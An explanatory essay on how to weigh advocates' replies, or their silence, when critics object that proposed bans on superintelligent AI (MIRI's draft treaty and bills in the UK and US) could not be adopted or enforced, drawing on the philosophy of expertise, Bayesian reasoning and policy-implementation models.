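# How to weigh advocates' arguments when feasibility objections go unanswered

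## What counts as a feasibility objection, and what counts as an answer

A feasibility objection is the claim that nobody could adopt, enforce or sustain a policy, regardless of whether its aims are good. People who advocate drastic interventions, meaning policies that would stop or reverse a major activity at high cost, often hear such objections. Some reply in detail, some concede the point or put it off, and some never mention it. A non-expert reader then has to decide how much weight to give the reply or the lack of one.

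For example, in November 2025 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on the dangers of advanced AI, published a draft treaty. The treaty would require the United States, China and later other countries to stop all work that could lead to superintelligence, roughly AI that outperforms people at every kind of thinking. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) starts from the premise that if anyone, anywhere builds such a system with present methods, the most likely result is catastrophe. A critic asks what would stop a country that refuses to join.

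MIRI makes a risk claim, that the danger is real, and a remedy claim, that this treaty would reduce it. The critic's question about the refusing country bears only on the remedy claim. Someone can accept everything MIRI writes about the danger and still expect the treaty to fail. But the words "anyone, anywhere" connect the two claims. If one project in one country is enough for catastrophe, a treaty with a single gap loses much of its value, so this version of the risk claim makes the remedy harder to defend.

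Advocates can argue at length that a risk is real but address whether their remedy would work only in the details of their proposal. In September 2026, the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced a bill to ban superintelligence in the UK. Nearly everything that the legal news service Out-Law quotes from his speech, in *Lawmakers seek ban on 'superintelligent' AI*, supports the claim about risk: nobody knows how to control such a system, and it could seize critical infrastructure. Even if all of that is true, a laboratory abroad could still build one. The first purpose listed in the *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*, which the campaign group ControlAI drafted, is to prevent development within the UK, but the bill would also oblige the government to seek a worldwide ban. That duty begins to answer the objection, though it leaves open what happens if the negotiations fail.

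The question matters now because legislators are considering such bills. Stan (2026) reported in *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* that more than 70 MPs and peers, including 15 former ministers, asked the prime minister to back Sobel's bill. The government opposes it. In the United States, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act the same month, with prison terms of up to 20 years for some violations. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, considered it unlikely to pass in a Republican-controlled Congress. Many people will learn about these arguments from an AI system's summary without reading the bills, and a summary of a few sentences can easily omit an objection or whether anyone answered it.

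### Five kinds of objection

"It can't be done" may refer to quite different obstacles. Five kinds cover most of them, here with invented examples:

- Technical: inspectors could not detect violations. (Nobody can tell from outside a data center whether its chips are training a banned model.)
- Political: nobody will adopt the policy. (No American president would sign this treaty.)
- Strategic: others will defect. (If the United States stops, China will carry on.)
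- Administrative: officials could not define or apply the terms. (No regulator could decide which systems count as superintelligent.)
- Durability: the policy will not last. (In fifteen years anyone will be able to train the banned system on cheap hardware.)

Sorting the objections is useful because a good reply to one kind can fail to answer another. Sanders responded to the argument that China would carry on by recalling that Ronald Reagan negotiated a nuclear treaty with Mikhail Gorbachev. The comparison is evidence that hostile powers can reach an agreement, which helps answer the political objection. A critic who expects China to stay out, or to sign and cheat, also needs an answer about detection and penalties. The same precedent could supply part of that answer, since MIRI cites the inspection rules in the two leaders' 1987 treaty as a model for monitoring chip factories.

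Casar left his proposal open to an administrative objection. In November 2026 he called for a short bill against recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that designs and builds better AI. When an interviewer asked how such a ban would work, he pointed to the September bill. Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'superintelligence' ban would criminalize today's AI* (2026) points out that this bill uses the term "recursive self-improvement" once and never defines it. The bill does list six "precursor" traits, any one of which would make a system illegal. The first is the capacity "to automate or greatly accelerate" AI research. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had just estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as in an earlier period, mostly because of AI used in research. Reason allows that people could argue either way about whether a doubling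 counts as "greatly" accelerating research, and an official would have to decide that before prosecuting anyone.

Reason's larger complaint is that the bill would outlaw systems already in use. This is an objection to the ban's scope, and it would stand even if officials could apply the bill in full. The sponsors, who also want to pause advanced AI development, may not see that scope as a fault. The fear that an enforcement agency would become tyrannical is likewise about the harm a successful ban could do. Critics often have both these worries and doubts about feasibility, and a reply to one should not count as a reply to the other.

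Over time, one of the five kinds can also turn into another. MIRI acknowledges that better algorithms and hardware will steadily make dangerous systems easier to train, so its draft restricts some research as well as large training runs. If that happens, smaller and less conspicuous facilities will be enough, and a problem of durability will become a technical problem of detection.

### Feasibility as a limit and as a matter of degree

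Philosophers have argued about what "feasible" means. The most useful distinction for this purpose comes from Gilabert and Lawford-Smith's *Political Feasibility* (2012), which proposes a categorical test that gives a yes or a no and a comparative test that ranks options as more or less feasible.

*The Two-Dimensional Analysis of Feasibility* (Silva 2019) restates the account in a form that is easy to apply. In the yes-or-no sense, an outcome is feasible at a given time if some agent, either a person or an organized group such as a state, could then do something that would bring it about. Only hard constraints, which are facts about logic, concepts, metaphysics and the laws of nature, can rule an outcome out in this sense. For example, nobody can travel back in time and kill Hitler before the war. In the sense of degree, feasibility is the probability P(O | A acts, S) of outcome O if agent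 A takes the relevant action under soft constraints S. Soft constraints, such as money, institutions, culture and other people's motivation, make an outcome less likely, but all of them can in principle be changed. Silva's example is American healthcare. Other countries run better and cheaper systems, so the obstacles to reform are political culture and vested interests, which persuasion and bargaining could shift.

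"Politically impossible" nearly always describes a soft constraint. A treaty that no government would sign this year breaks no law of physics. MIRI relies on this difference when it answers the objection that states lack the political will, replying that this is "often true of many policies right up until it suddenly isn't." That reply works against critics who meant "impossible" literally, but most mean that adoption is very unlikely. It is a weaker answer to them, because a chance above zero could be one in three or one in ten thousand. MIRI does name events that might change minds, such as a near miss or a surge of public support, and it sketches a path that starts with a joint American and Chinese pledge not to use AI for attacks on critical infrastructure. These details bear on how likely adoption is, but MIRI gives no probability for any of them.

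Feasibility also depends on who is acting. On this account, other people's motivation counts as a constraint on an agent, but the agent's own does not. A president's reluctance is an obstacle for a campaign group but a choice for the president, so a head of government who calls a measure politically impossible may only be announcing a decision to oppose it. A treaty complicates this because neither Washington nor Beijing controls whether the other is willing.

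In *Analyzing Feasibility Constraints*, the political philosopher David Wiens objects that the probability account assumes the relevant agents try, so it misses the many everyday judgments about obstacles that keep people from trying at all. That omission is serious for drastic interventions, because "nobody will adopt it" is a prediction that nobody will try. The practical remedy is to ask separately how likely governments are to attempt the policy and how likely the attempt is to succeed.

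Wiens has also argued against the distinction between hard and soft constraints, saying that the world's money, technology and motivation are finite and so set hard limits of their own. Silva replies that a policy needing infinite money was always impossible in the yes-or-no sense, and that many other obstacles are still soft. This seems right as far as it goes, but Wiens is also right that goals compete. A government might have the leverage to negotiate an AI treaty or a trade settlement with China, but not both. Silva would deal with that at a second stage, after judging each goal separately.

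Both senses of feasibility change with time, so a verdict on feasibility should say what date it applies to. Silva gives the example of someone who knows no Portuguese, who cannot speak it fluently today but might after some years of study. Similarly, an inspection method that nobody has invented yet cannot be used now but might be later. With AI, a halt can also become less feasible, since MIRI itself warns that delay makes one harder to enforce.

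### Five answer statuses

Whether an objection has been answered shows where it stands in a debate, but not who is right, because an advocate can answer an objection badly and an unanswered objection can be foolish.

| Status | Test |
|---|---|
| Answered | An advocate gives a reason that, if true, would remove or shrink the obstacle, and no critic in the sources searched contests it. |
| Answered but disputed | An advocate gives such a reason, and a critic contests that reason instead of merely repeating the objection. |
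| Conceded | An advocate accepts that the obstacle is real and that the policy does not overcome it, or not entirely. |
| Deferred | An advocate accepts that the question needs an answer and leaves it to a later time, another body or further research. |
| Not addressed in the sources searched | No passage in a named set of sources takes up the objection. |

The list of precursor traits answers the administrative objection to the Sanders–Casar bill by serving as a definition, but Reason disputes the list.

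The objection that a country might refuse to join a pause is harder to classify, because it has to be split into parts that each have one status. In a separate post, MIRI's governance researchers answer the question of whether an outsider could get enough chips, arguing that a coalition controlling the supply of advanced chips could deny outsiders the hardware they would need. They concede that some danger would remain, writing that "Without global coverage, a pause cannot fully eliminate the risk". They partly defer the question of which pressures would bring a holdout in, saying they do not know every method and incentive that member states would eventually use.

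Concessions need careful wording, because a summary can turn an admission that something is difficult into an admission that it is impossible. In his 2025 talk *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, MIRI researcher Aaron Scher acknowledged that verifying compliance with a treaty would be challenging, particularly when inspectors have to tell benign AI work from dangerous work. He also proposed an international body to do the monitoring. A summary reporting that advocates admit a halt is unverifiable would get his position wrong, since he conceded only that verification would be difficult.

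Some deferrals are firmer than others. MIRI's draft treaty leaves the updating of technical thresholds to a named body and sets rules for overruling it, which is about as firm as a deferral gets. A much looser one, from a government that has not adopted a ban, appears in Hansard's *Superintelligent AI* (2026), the record of a House of Lords session that January. Lord Clement-Jones asked how ministers could claim to take superintelligence seriously when they had not even published the consultation they had promised. Baroness Lloyd of Effra, the minister, replied that the government does not speculate about legislation in future sessions and would keep the House updated. Her answer still counts as "deferred", but an accurate report would mention that she gave no date and did not commit to holding the consultation.

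### Silence and changes of subject

Labeling an objection "not addressed" means only that a search found no reply. Advocates scatter their replies across books, interviews, websites and draft laws, and nobody reads all of them. Someone who had read only Cappelletti's report on the Sanders bill could correctly write that it gives no account of what happens if China refuses to cooperate. But it would be false to write that advocates of a ban have no account, because MIRI has published one at length. The label should therefore list the sources searched, the date of the search and the advocate concerned. The advocate matters because Sanders may well reject parts of MIRI's reply, such as the provision for military action as a last resort.

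Some replies don't answer the objection. In the same Lords session, Lord St John of Bletso asked what economic and labor-market risks superintelligent AI would bring, as distinct from generative AI. The minister said that the AI Security Institute, the government's AI research body, had reported a sharp rise in capabilities and was tracking those that might test the limits of human control. Even if all of this is accurate, a listener learns nothing from it about jobs. A reply can be tested by assuming it is entirely true and asking whether the obstacle now looks any smaller. If it doesn't, the objection remains unaddressed in that exchange.

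When a critic doubts that a drastic policy would work, the most common way for an advocate to change the subject is to describe the danger again. Sometimes, though, the danger is relevant to the objection. On the website for their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares address the question *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?* They begin, "Not if they understand the threat." This restates the risk, but it also bears on the strategic objection, because a government that expected superintelligence to kill its own people would have little reason to race to build it. It does not answer the objection for a government that disagrees about the danger, which is the case the critic had in mind. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that such a government might exist, and they go on to discuss monitoring, enforcement and, if all else fails, military force. The objection's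 status should depend on those later paragraphs, which contain their answer to the critic.

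## What an advocate's silence is evidence of

When a reader searches for an advocate's reply to an objection and finds none, the advocate may have no good answer, may have published one in a book the reader hasn't opened, or may have thought the objection too weak to bother with. Few readers can work out for themselves whether the objection has a good answer. To judge whether a country could hide a banned training run, for example, they would need to know how much electricity the chips draw and what satellites can detect.

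Philosophers use the word "novice" for someone who must judge between experts but can't check their specialist claims. Philosophers disagree about how much a novice can learn from the way experts argue, and so about how much an unanswered objection should count.

### A novice and two experts

Much of this debate starts from a problem that the philosopher Alvin Goldman set out in *Experts* (2001). A novice has to decide which of two apparent experts to trust more when they contradict each other. Much of what they say is "esoteric", meaning the novice can't tell whether it is true. The rest is "exoteric", meaning an outsider can check it. In a dispute about an AI treaty, whether inspectors could spot a hidden training run from its electricity use is esoteric, while whether the draft treaty mentions inspectors is exoteric.

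Goldman lists five sources of evidence that a novice could use:

- the arguments that the experts give for their own views and against their rival's
- agreement from other experts
- appraisals by people who are qualified to judge experts, including degrees and other credentials
- signs of interests or biases
- the experts' track records

Goldman thinks track records may be the best of these. In 2000, only an astronomer could say whether there would be an eclipse over Santa Fe on April 22, 2130, but on that day anyone in the city will be able to see whether the prediction was right. Nobody can check the advocates of a worldwide AI halt this way, because governments have never tried one. Interests are often easier to check. He cites a review of studies of new cancer drugs, in which 38% of the studies sponsored by nonprofits reached unfavorable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored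 by drug companies. In the AI debate, though, both sides have something at stake. AI companies would lose revenue under a ban, and campaign groups need donors who take the danger seriously.

A novice often has only the experts' arguments to go on. A novice who could verify an expert's premises and see that they support the conclusion would have a direct reason to believe it. Goldman accepts that this is hard when experts disagree, so he proposes an indirect route, which he calls dialectical superiority. Suppose that whenever Baker offers evidence, Adams offers an apparent rebuttal, but Baker never rebuts Adams. The novice cannot tell whether any of Adams's rebuttals are sound, but Goldman argues that the pattern is still a sign, though not a conclusive one, that Adams has more expertise on the question.

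This inference has two steps. First, the novice concludes that Adams has more information than Baker, or uses it better, because that best explains why Adams always has a reply and Baker never does. Second, the novice infers that this greater expertise makes Adams more likely to be right. Either step can fail. Baker might have been silent because the moderator ran out of time. And Adams could be an engineer who knows far more than Baker about detecting data centers, but still be wrong about whether Beijing will sign a treaty.

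Goldman also considers how quickly and smoothly an expert replies. Fluency may suggest that the expert has already thought through an opponent's points, but Goldman warns that skilled debaters and well-coached witnesses can create the same impression through polish alone. He cites the legal scholar Scott Brewer, who pointed out that demeanor is an especially poor guide where people pay well for a convincing one, as they do in adversarial legal systems.

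Two features of Goldman's example matter when the evidence is a missing answer. Baker's silence lasts through a whole exchange, and it occurs in a debate where Baker hears each point and can respond. By contrast, an advocate who publishes a short article in March has not ignored an objection that a critic first raises in April.

### Coached debaters and real experts

Neil Levy (2024), in *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, argues that Goldman's tests fail in the disputes where novices most need them. Dialectical superiority can separate people who know a subject well from people who have barely read about it, but long public disputes attract practiced speakers on both sides. Levy expects well-prepared debaters to outshine experts "every single time", unless the experts are also skilled at debating. Drawing on a 2017 paper by Alexander Guerrero, he argues that a rebuttal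 that convinces a layperson is evidence of familiarity with the issues and rhetorical skill, both of which an industry spokesman can have.

In an essay also called *Experts*, Thomas Grundmann agrees that a quack might perform as well as a competent expert, or better. He considers tightening the test so that only correct replies count, but doubts that a novice could then apply it. Watson (2025), in *Expert Authority and Objectivity*, likewise argues that the public is not equipped to judge disagreements between experts.

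Levy objects more broadly that novices who apply Goldman's list end up judging a field they have no competence in. He compares them to an expert on viral evolution who pronounces on whether a lockdown's benefits exceed its costs. He says people use tests like Goldman's mainly to extend trust they already have, so each side respects the credentials its own institutions issue. If he is right, whether readers take MIRI's replies as rebuttals or evasions will tend to depend on whether they already trust it.

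Elizabeth Anderson was more hopeful, and argued in a 2011 paper that laypeople with internet access and basic research skills can judge whom to believe about climate change. According to *Non experts* (Pérez-González and Jiménez-Buedo 2023), she thought such people could discover that climate deniers evade peer review and show "dialogic irrationality", which roughly means repeating a claim after others have publicly refuted it, without responding to the refutation. Grundmann takes other warning signs from her paper, such as misrepresenting opponents and cherry-picking evidence. He adds that these signs count against a speaker, but their absence does not count in the speaker's favor, because plenty of honest and impartial people are not experts.

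Levy's objection is strongest when a reply merely sounds good, and much of it does not apply when there is no reply. Judging whether a rebuttal works takes expertise, but finding out whether an advocate has published one mostly takes patience. A novice can see that MIRI has written about countries that refuse to join its treaty, even without knowing whether the plan would succeed. Some expertise is still necessary, because a novice might not realize that a technical passage about tracking chip sales is part of the answer to a question about secret data centers.

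The test can also count against the wrong people. A coached debater who has no good answer will usually give a bad one, while a real expert who is slow on stage may say nothing. Favoring fluent replies also puts candid advocates at a disadvantage. When MIRI's researchers admitted that they did not know every incentive a coalition would use on a holdout, they probably sounded weaker than an advocate who would have named two and moved on. Silence is therefore stronger evidence in writing, where the advocate has had time to prepare. It is stronger still if the advocate has clearly seen the objection and keeps repeating the original claim, which is the behavior Anderson described.

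### "I would have heard about it by now"

People often conclude that a claim is false because they haven't heard it before. The philosopher Sanford Goldberg examined this habit in *If that were true I would have heard about it by now* (2011) and later in the Illinois Times. If nobody has told you that the Eiffel Tower has collapsed, it probably hasn't. But Goldberg also describes a progressive friend who wrongly denied that extreme world poverty had fallen significantly over two decades. The friend assumed he would have heard, but the news had paid the decline little attention.

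The inference is good only if one's sources would have carried the news. Pedersen and Kallestrup (2013), in *The epistemology of absence-based inference*, list five conditions that Goldberg sets. For a reader who is wondering whether an advocate has answered an objection, they come to roughly this:

- Source existence: the reader relies on someone who follows the debate.
- Reliable coverage: that source would find a good answer and report it.
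- Sufficient interval: enough time has passed since the critic raised the objection.
- Silence: the source has reported no answer.
- Receptivity: the reader would have noticed a report.

An inference from an advocate's silence is often weak because press coverage may leave out an answer the advocate has given. A journalist writing about a bill to ban superintelligence has more reason to quote the sponsor's most alarming sentence than to read the campaign's FAQ. The answer may also have to be passed on several times before it reaches the public. Pedersen and Kallestrup take up Axel Gelfert's point that evidence has to spread beyond whoever first has it. If an advocate answers an objection in an appendix to a technical report, a specialist newsletter might mention it, but a newspaper probably won't.

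Goldberg is particularly concerned about news sources that select their coverage by party. His example is a loyal Fox News viewer who dismisses reliable reports about climate change because he has never seen them on Fox. Similarly, someone whose favorite commentators all think an AI ban is absurd will hear the objections many times and may never hear a reply, even if many exist.

When a source covers a subject well, a lack of evidence for a claim can be strong evidence against it. Pedersen and Kallestrup imagine a source so dependable on some subject that, for nearly every claim p, the reader has evidence for p if and only if p is true. A reader with no evidence for p can then infer that p is probably false. Because the same rule applies to not-p, the reader also has evidence that p is false. So the slogan that absence of evidence is not evidence of absence does not hold in general. Donald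 Rumsfeld used it against critics of the Iraq war who had pointed to the lack of evidence for weapons of mass destruction, and Pedersen and Kallestrup are inclined to think he had no right to.

### A worked example

Since John Locke, logicians have treated the "argument from ignorance" as a fallacy. A typical example is the claim that ghosts exist because nobody has proved that they don't. *A Bayesian approach to the argument from ignorance* (Oaksford and Hahn, 2004) argues that some arguments of this form are legitimate when treated as reasoning about probabilities, and that the textbook examples are just weak. *The rationality of informal argumentation* (Hahn and Oaksford, 2007) develops a theory in which the strength of such an argument depends on its content. Hahn, Oaksford and Bayindir also report experimental evidence for their account.

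The calculation uses Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising a probability when new evidence comes in. Let G mean that a good answer to the objection exists, and let N mean that the reader finds no reply. Then:

P(G | N) = P(N | G) × P(G) / [P(N | G) × P(G) + P(N | not G) × P(not G)]

Suppose a critic objects that a country could split a banned training run among many small data centers. A reader has no idea whether there is a good answer and starts at 50%. She spends an afternoon going through advocates' websites, reports and interviews, and finds nothing. She estimates that if a good answer existed, a search this thorough would still miss it 20% of the time. If none existed, she would find no reply 90% of the time. In the other 10%, an advocate would have offered a bad answer that she took for a reply. The probability that a good answer exists is now:

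(0.20 × 0.50) / (0.20 × 0.50 + 0.90 × 0.50) = 0.10 / 0.55, or about 18%

Her neighbor also starts at 50%, but he has read only one short article by an advocate. An article that short would omit even a good answer 80% of the time. His estimate falls only to 0.40 / 0.85, or about 47%, so he has learned almost nothing from the silence.

The strength of silence as evidence depends on how much more likely it is when no good answer exists than when one does. For the woman who searched all afternoon, it was 4.5 times as likely, but for her neighbor it was only slightly more likely, so their results differ. If silence is equally likely either way, it is no evidence, however long it lasts.

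Readers can easily be too confident about the 20%. Before a reader can find a good answer, someone has to think of it, an advocate has to publish it, and the reader has to come across it. Even if each of these happens 80% of the time, all three happen only about 51% of the time. The chance of finding nothing when a good answer exists is then 49%, and finding nothing lowers the probability that one exists only to 35%.

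A reader's own opinions can make this worse. Pérez-González and Jiménez-Buedo criticize Goldman's tradition for assuming that novices are competent and unbiased, when real people more readily accept messages that fit what they already believe. A reader who dislikes the idea of a ban may search for only ten minutes and still feel that the search was thorough. This arithmetic also won't help people who never notice that an answer is missing, which is common among audiences.

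### Innocent causes of silence

Advocates have many reasons not to answer an objection they could answer. The table shows how some of these reasons would change the result. The percentages are invented, and every row starts from a 50% chance that a good answer exists.

| Situation | No reply found if a good answer exists | No reply found if none exists | Chance of a good answer after silence |
|---|---|---|---|
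| Thorough search | 20% | 90% | 18% |
| One short article | 80% | 90% | 47% |
| Small group with little time to reply | 50% | 90% | 36% |
| Half of the answers are in places the reader did not search | 60% | 90% | 40% |
| 200 objections, of which the advocates answer 20 at random | 90% | 99% | 48% |

Lack of space is the easiest cause of silence to check, because the reader can look for something longer by the same advocate. If a 300-page book on how to enforce a treaty also leaves the objection out, lack of space doesn't explain the omission.

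How much work a reply takes depends on the advocate and on the kind of objection. An advocate can answer "No president would sign this" in a few paragraphs, though the answer may not be a good one. Answering the claim that inspectors could not detect small data centers might take engineers several months. A volunteer group's silence on that claim is weak evidence, even if its members have answered every political objection. The same silence from an institute with a team of engineers would be stronger evidence.

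Advocates who face hundreds of objections usually don't choose which to answer at random. If they did, silence about any one objection would mean little. Most would start with the ones they hear most often, so silence about a prominent objection, such as what happens if China refuses to cooperate, means much more than the table suggests. Silence about an objection that somebody posted once in a comment thread means almost nothing.

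If the answer may have appeared elsewhere, the solution is to look there. The woman in the example wanted to know whether any good answer exists, so even a reply from an arms-control specialist with no connection to the campaign would count.

The objections an advocate does answer can also make a gap more or less suspicious. Hahn and colleagues studied how weakly positive information can lower people's opinion of something, an effect known as being "damned by faint praise". If a job reference mentions only that the candidate is punctual, the employer will suspect that the referee had nothing better to report. Similarly, an advocate who answers nine minor objections at length but skips the tenth, which everyone considers the hardest, may have no good answer to it. The advocate had the space and time to reply, so the gap is stronger evidence of this than it would be in an article that answered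 no objections.

Suppose that coaching lets advocates who have no good answer produce a convincing reply 70% of the time. If the reader finds a convincing reply, the probability that a good answer exists then rises from 50% to only 53%, compared with 89% in the original example. If she finds none, the probability still falls to 40%. With these numbers, coaching makes a reply nearly worthless as evidence, but silence keeps some value. This supports treating a missing answer differently from a well-rehearsed one, though Levy would be right to add that practiced advocates will seldom be silent.

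A second group's silence adds less evidence if it depends on the first group's. If two organizations are silent, and their silences are independent and each as strong evidence as in the original example, the probability falls to about 5%. If one organization copies its material from the other, the probability stays at 18%. Goldman makes a similar point about experts who agree. A second expert's agreement adds weight only if that expert is more likely to go along with the first when the claim is true than when it is false. A guru's thousand devoted followers add nothing to the guru's own opinion, because they would have agreed with him whether or not he was right. Organizations that campaign for an AI halt read and cite one another, so a reader should usually treat their silences as overlapping evidence.

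### Objections that experts ignore because they are bad

An objection can also go unanswered because the people who could answer it see that it is poor. Levy (2026) argues in *Social Epistemic Warrant?* that laypeople can be justified in trusting experts who leave objections unanswered. He is replying to Ava Thomas Wright and Hrishikesh Joshi. Wright argued in 2021 that laypeople cannot tell good objections from bad ones, so they can trust experts only if they are sure the experts can answer every objection. Wright concluded that nobody should censor even foolish objections. Joshi added in 2025 that experts must actually answer objections in public.

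Levy replies that if laypeople cannot recognize a good objection, they cannot recognize a good answer either. Public replies would not help them, since for all they could tell the experts might be answering with "smoke and mirrors". He thinks laypeople can instead rely on an inference related to Goldberg's: if the objection were good, experts would have dealt with it by now. This requires that experts would have addressed the objection if it deserved a response, that they would have changed their minds if it was strong enough, and that the public would have heard about the change. Levy accepts that the last condition fails for small or obscure matters. A slight revision to the estimated range of global warming would not make the news, so nobody can dismiss a video that proposes one merely because they haven't heard of it.

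So two people can draw opposite conclusions from the same silence. One thinks advocates would have published a good answer if they had one, and the other thinks they would have responded if the objection were good. Who is right depends largely on who is silent. Levy has in mind a scientific community that reliably revises its views. A campaign group exists to win a policy and is unlikely to announce that an objection has changed its mind, so his second condition is doubtful for such a group. His argument works better for independent specialists. If people who design inspection systems for nuclear treaties knew about the objection to an AI treaty and did not think it worth discussing, that would be some reason to think it weak.

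Another reason for caution in applying Levy's argument to feasibility is that, as he explains, Wright took her argument from John Stuart Mill. Mill held that scientists can be sure of their results without constant public debate, but that claims about morals, religion or politics need it. Whether governments would adopt a treaty, and whether later governments would keep to it, are largely political questions. Levy also concedes that this kind of trust may feel the same whether or not it is well placed. Someone who rightly ignores a bad objection to good science may have no better reasons, as far as they can tell, than someone who wrongly ignores a good objection to bad science.

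### Who bears the burden of proof

Even after a careful search, a reader may have to make a decision with only a middling probability. People then often appeal to the burden of proof, which determines who loses the argument if neither side makes its case. In a 2023 essay against an AI pause, the researcher Nora Belrose placed the burden on those who want a moratorium, because governments do not pause most new technologies. On this view, governments should adopt such a heavy-handed measure only if its benefits would clearly and significantly outweigh its drawbacks. By that standard, an advocate who leaves a serious feasibility objection unanswered has failed to make the case, even if a good answer exists.

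The usual reply is that people who build a risky technology should have to show that it is safe. Regulators already require this of companies that make new drugs and airliners. In its 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on risks from AI, similarly argued that developers should build powerful AI systems only once they are confident that the risks will be manageable. On this view, the silence that matters is the developers', and a company that cannot explain how it would control a superintelligent system should not be allowed to build one.

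Both views are reasonable, and they conflict less than they seem to because they mostly concern different claims. The reply about risky technology concerns whether the technology is dangerous. If developers cannot show that their systems are safe, that is a reason to want them to stop, but it does not show that a treaty would stop them. Someone who proposes a treaty is claiming that it would work, or at least that it is worth trying, and should be able to say why.

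Critics also need evidence when they make predictions. Asking what would happen if China refused to join requires none, but Belrose predicted that a realistic pause would push research into illegal laboratories and into countries with looser safety rules. A reader can fairly ask for evidence of that, and should notice if critics leave the advocates' replies unanswered. Dialectical superiority in Goldman's sense requires that one side keeps answering while the other doesn't, so neither side has it if both ignore each other's hardest questions.

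Belrose also feared that the institutions needed to enforce a worldwide pause would raise the risk of permanent global tyranny. No answer about feasibility would remove that worry. Advocates with little time might sensibly focus on critics they could persuade, which is another reason their silence may not mean they lack an answer.

Placing the burden of proof on one side does not change what the silence is evidence of. Two readers who make the same search and the same estimates should both arrive at 18%, even if one puts the burden on advocates and the other on developers, though they will differ over how sure they need to be before supporting a ban. Silence is stronger evidence that someone lacks a good answer when they have a duty to reply. If the law requires an agency to answer significant objections to a rule, the agency will seldom withhold a good answer, whereas a campaign group is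 free to ignore objections.

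## How an unresolved objection changes the case for a policy

The woman in the worked example finished her afternoon of searching with an 18% chance that anyone has a good answer to the objection about small data centers. To decide whether to support a treaty, she needs a different number: the chance that the treaty would work. Suppose she thinks it has a 20% chance if a good answer exists and a 2% chance if none does. Before she searched, when she put the odds of a good answer at 50%, the treaty's chance was:

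(0.50 × 0.20) + (0.50 × 0.02) = 11%

After the search, the treaty's estimated chance of success is (0.18 × 0.20) + (0.82 × 0.02), or about 5%. Finding no answer has roughly halved the estimate, but the treaty could still succeed.

Her estimate of the danger should not change. Say she puts the chance of catastrophe at 10% without a treaty and 2% with one that works. Attempting a treaty then lowers the overall risk to 9.1% on her first estimate of its chance of working, but only to 9.6% on her second. A hopeless remedy means that more of the danger will remain, though critics sometimes talk as if it made the danger less worrying.

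### When an attempt is worth making

A simple rule combines these numbers. An attempt is worth making if

p × B > C + (1 − p) × H

where p is the chance of success, B is the benefit of success, C is the cost of trying, and H is the harm that a failed attempt does. The risk claim affects B, because preventing a likely catastrophe is worth more than preventing an unlikely one. A feasibility objection mainly lowers p.

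To illustrate the rule with invented numbers, suppose success is worth 100 points (B), trying costs 2 (C), and failure does 5 points of harm (H). At the woman's original 11% chance of success, the expected benefit is 11 points and the cost plus expected harm is 2 + (0.89 × 5), or about 6.5, so the attempt is worth making. At 5% it isn't, because the expected benefit falls to 5 points while the cost plus expected harm rises to nearly 7. Rearranging the rule gives a break-even chance of (C + H) / (B + H), which here is 7/105, or about 6.7%.

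An unanswered objection changes the decision only when it moves the estimated chance of success across the break-even point. If success were worth 1,000 points, the break-even chance would be only 0.7%, and she should back the attempt whether or not anyone has answered the objection. If success were worth 100 points but failure did 20 points of harm, the break-even chance would be 18%, and she should have rejected the attempt before she started searching.

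Economists have used a version of this rule for decades. Zeckhauser (1981), in *Preferred Policies When There is a Concern for Probability of Adoption*, examined ten major pieces of American environmental legislation from the 1970s. Some bills with serious support failed, and it was unclear until the final vote whether they would pass. Zeckhauser therefore treated feasibility as a matter of degree, as Silva later did. He recommended choosing the policy with the highest product of net benefit and probability of adoption, even if another policy would do more good once adopted.

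For advocates who are tempted to ask for less, it matters both how likely each policy is to pass and how much good it would do. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at MIRI, estimates that if the United States paused alone, it might gain around six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. Even if Congress were ten times as likely to pass an American pause as to ratify a worldwide treaty, the American pause would be the worse choice if it did less than a tenth as much good.

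Zeckhauser's basic model leaves out H because it assumes that a defeated bill leaves things as they were. That assumption is often reasonable for a tax on leaded gasoline, but it is one of the main points in dispute for an AI halt.

### Seventy agreements

In 1973 the political scientists Jeffrey Pressman and Aaron Wildavsky published *Implementation*, a study of a federal program to create jobs in Oakland, California. Hardly anyone opposed the program, but it produced few of the jobs its sponsors had promised. Pressman and Wildavsky explained this by counting the separate agreements the program needed from agencies, local officials and others, and they arrived at 70. If each agreement has a 95% chance and they are all independent, the chance of getting every one is:

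0.95^70 = 3%

If a plan needs a series of independent agreements, each with a 95% chance of being reached, the chance of reaching them all falls below one half at the fourteenth. Few people would call a step with those odds an obstacle, so someone who checks the steps one at a time can miss how unlikely the whole plan is to succeed.

The result is very sensitive to the odds at each step. At 99% instead of 95%, the chance of getting all 70 agreements is 49%, and people usually can't tell whether an official's chance of approving is 95% or 99%. Alexander (1989) reviewed the model in *Improbable Implementation* and found that its probabilities had no empirical basis and that it fits only one special case of how governments carry out policy. The model makes the success of any federal program look like a paradox, even though many federal programs succeed.

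Elinor Bowen offered a more hopeful calculation in 1982. An official who says no in March may say yes in June. If every step allows two independent tries, each with a 95% chance of success, the chance of failing both is 0.05 × 0.05, or 0.25%. Each step then succeeds 99.75% of the time, and all 70 succeed 84% of the time. Bowen also pointed out that people who run programs can bundle agreements. If they combined the 70 agreements into ten packages, each with a 95% chance, they would get all ten 60% of the time.

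Bowen's 84% depends on the second try being as likely to succeed as the first. Often it won't be, because the official's reason for refusing still applies. If only half of those who refuse would change their minds when asked again, each step succeeds 97.5% of the time and the whole plan 17% of the time. If one in five would, the plan succeeds 6% of the time.

A repeated attempt can also be more promising than the first. In Zeckhauser's sample, the strip mining law passed in 1977 on its fourth attempt. The new administration favored it, and the industry had come to accept it as inevitable. Its sponsors had also made major concessions to mining companies and limited the law to coal, which ended the copper industry's opposition. So persistence raised p, but some of the increase came from the sponsors accepting a smaller B.

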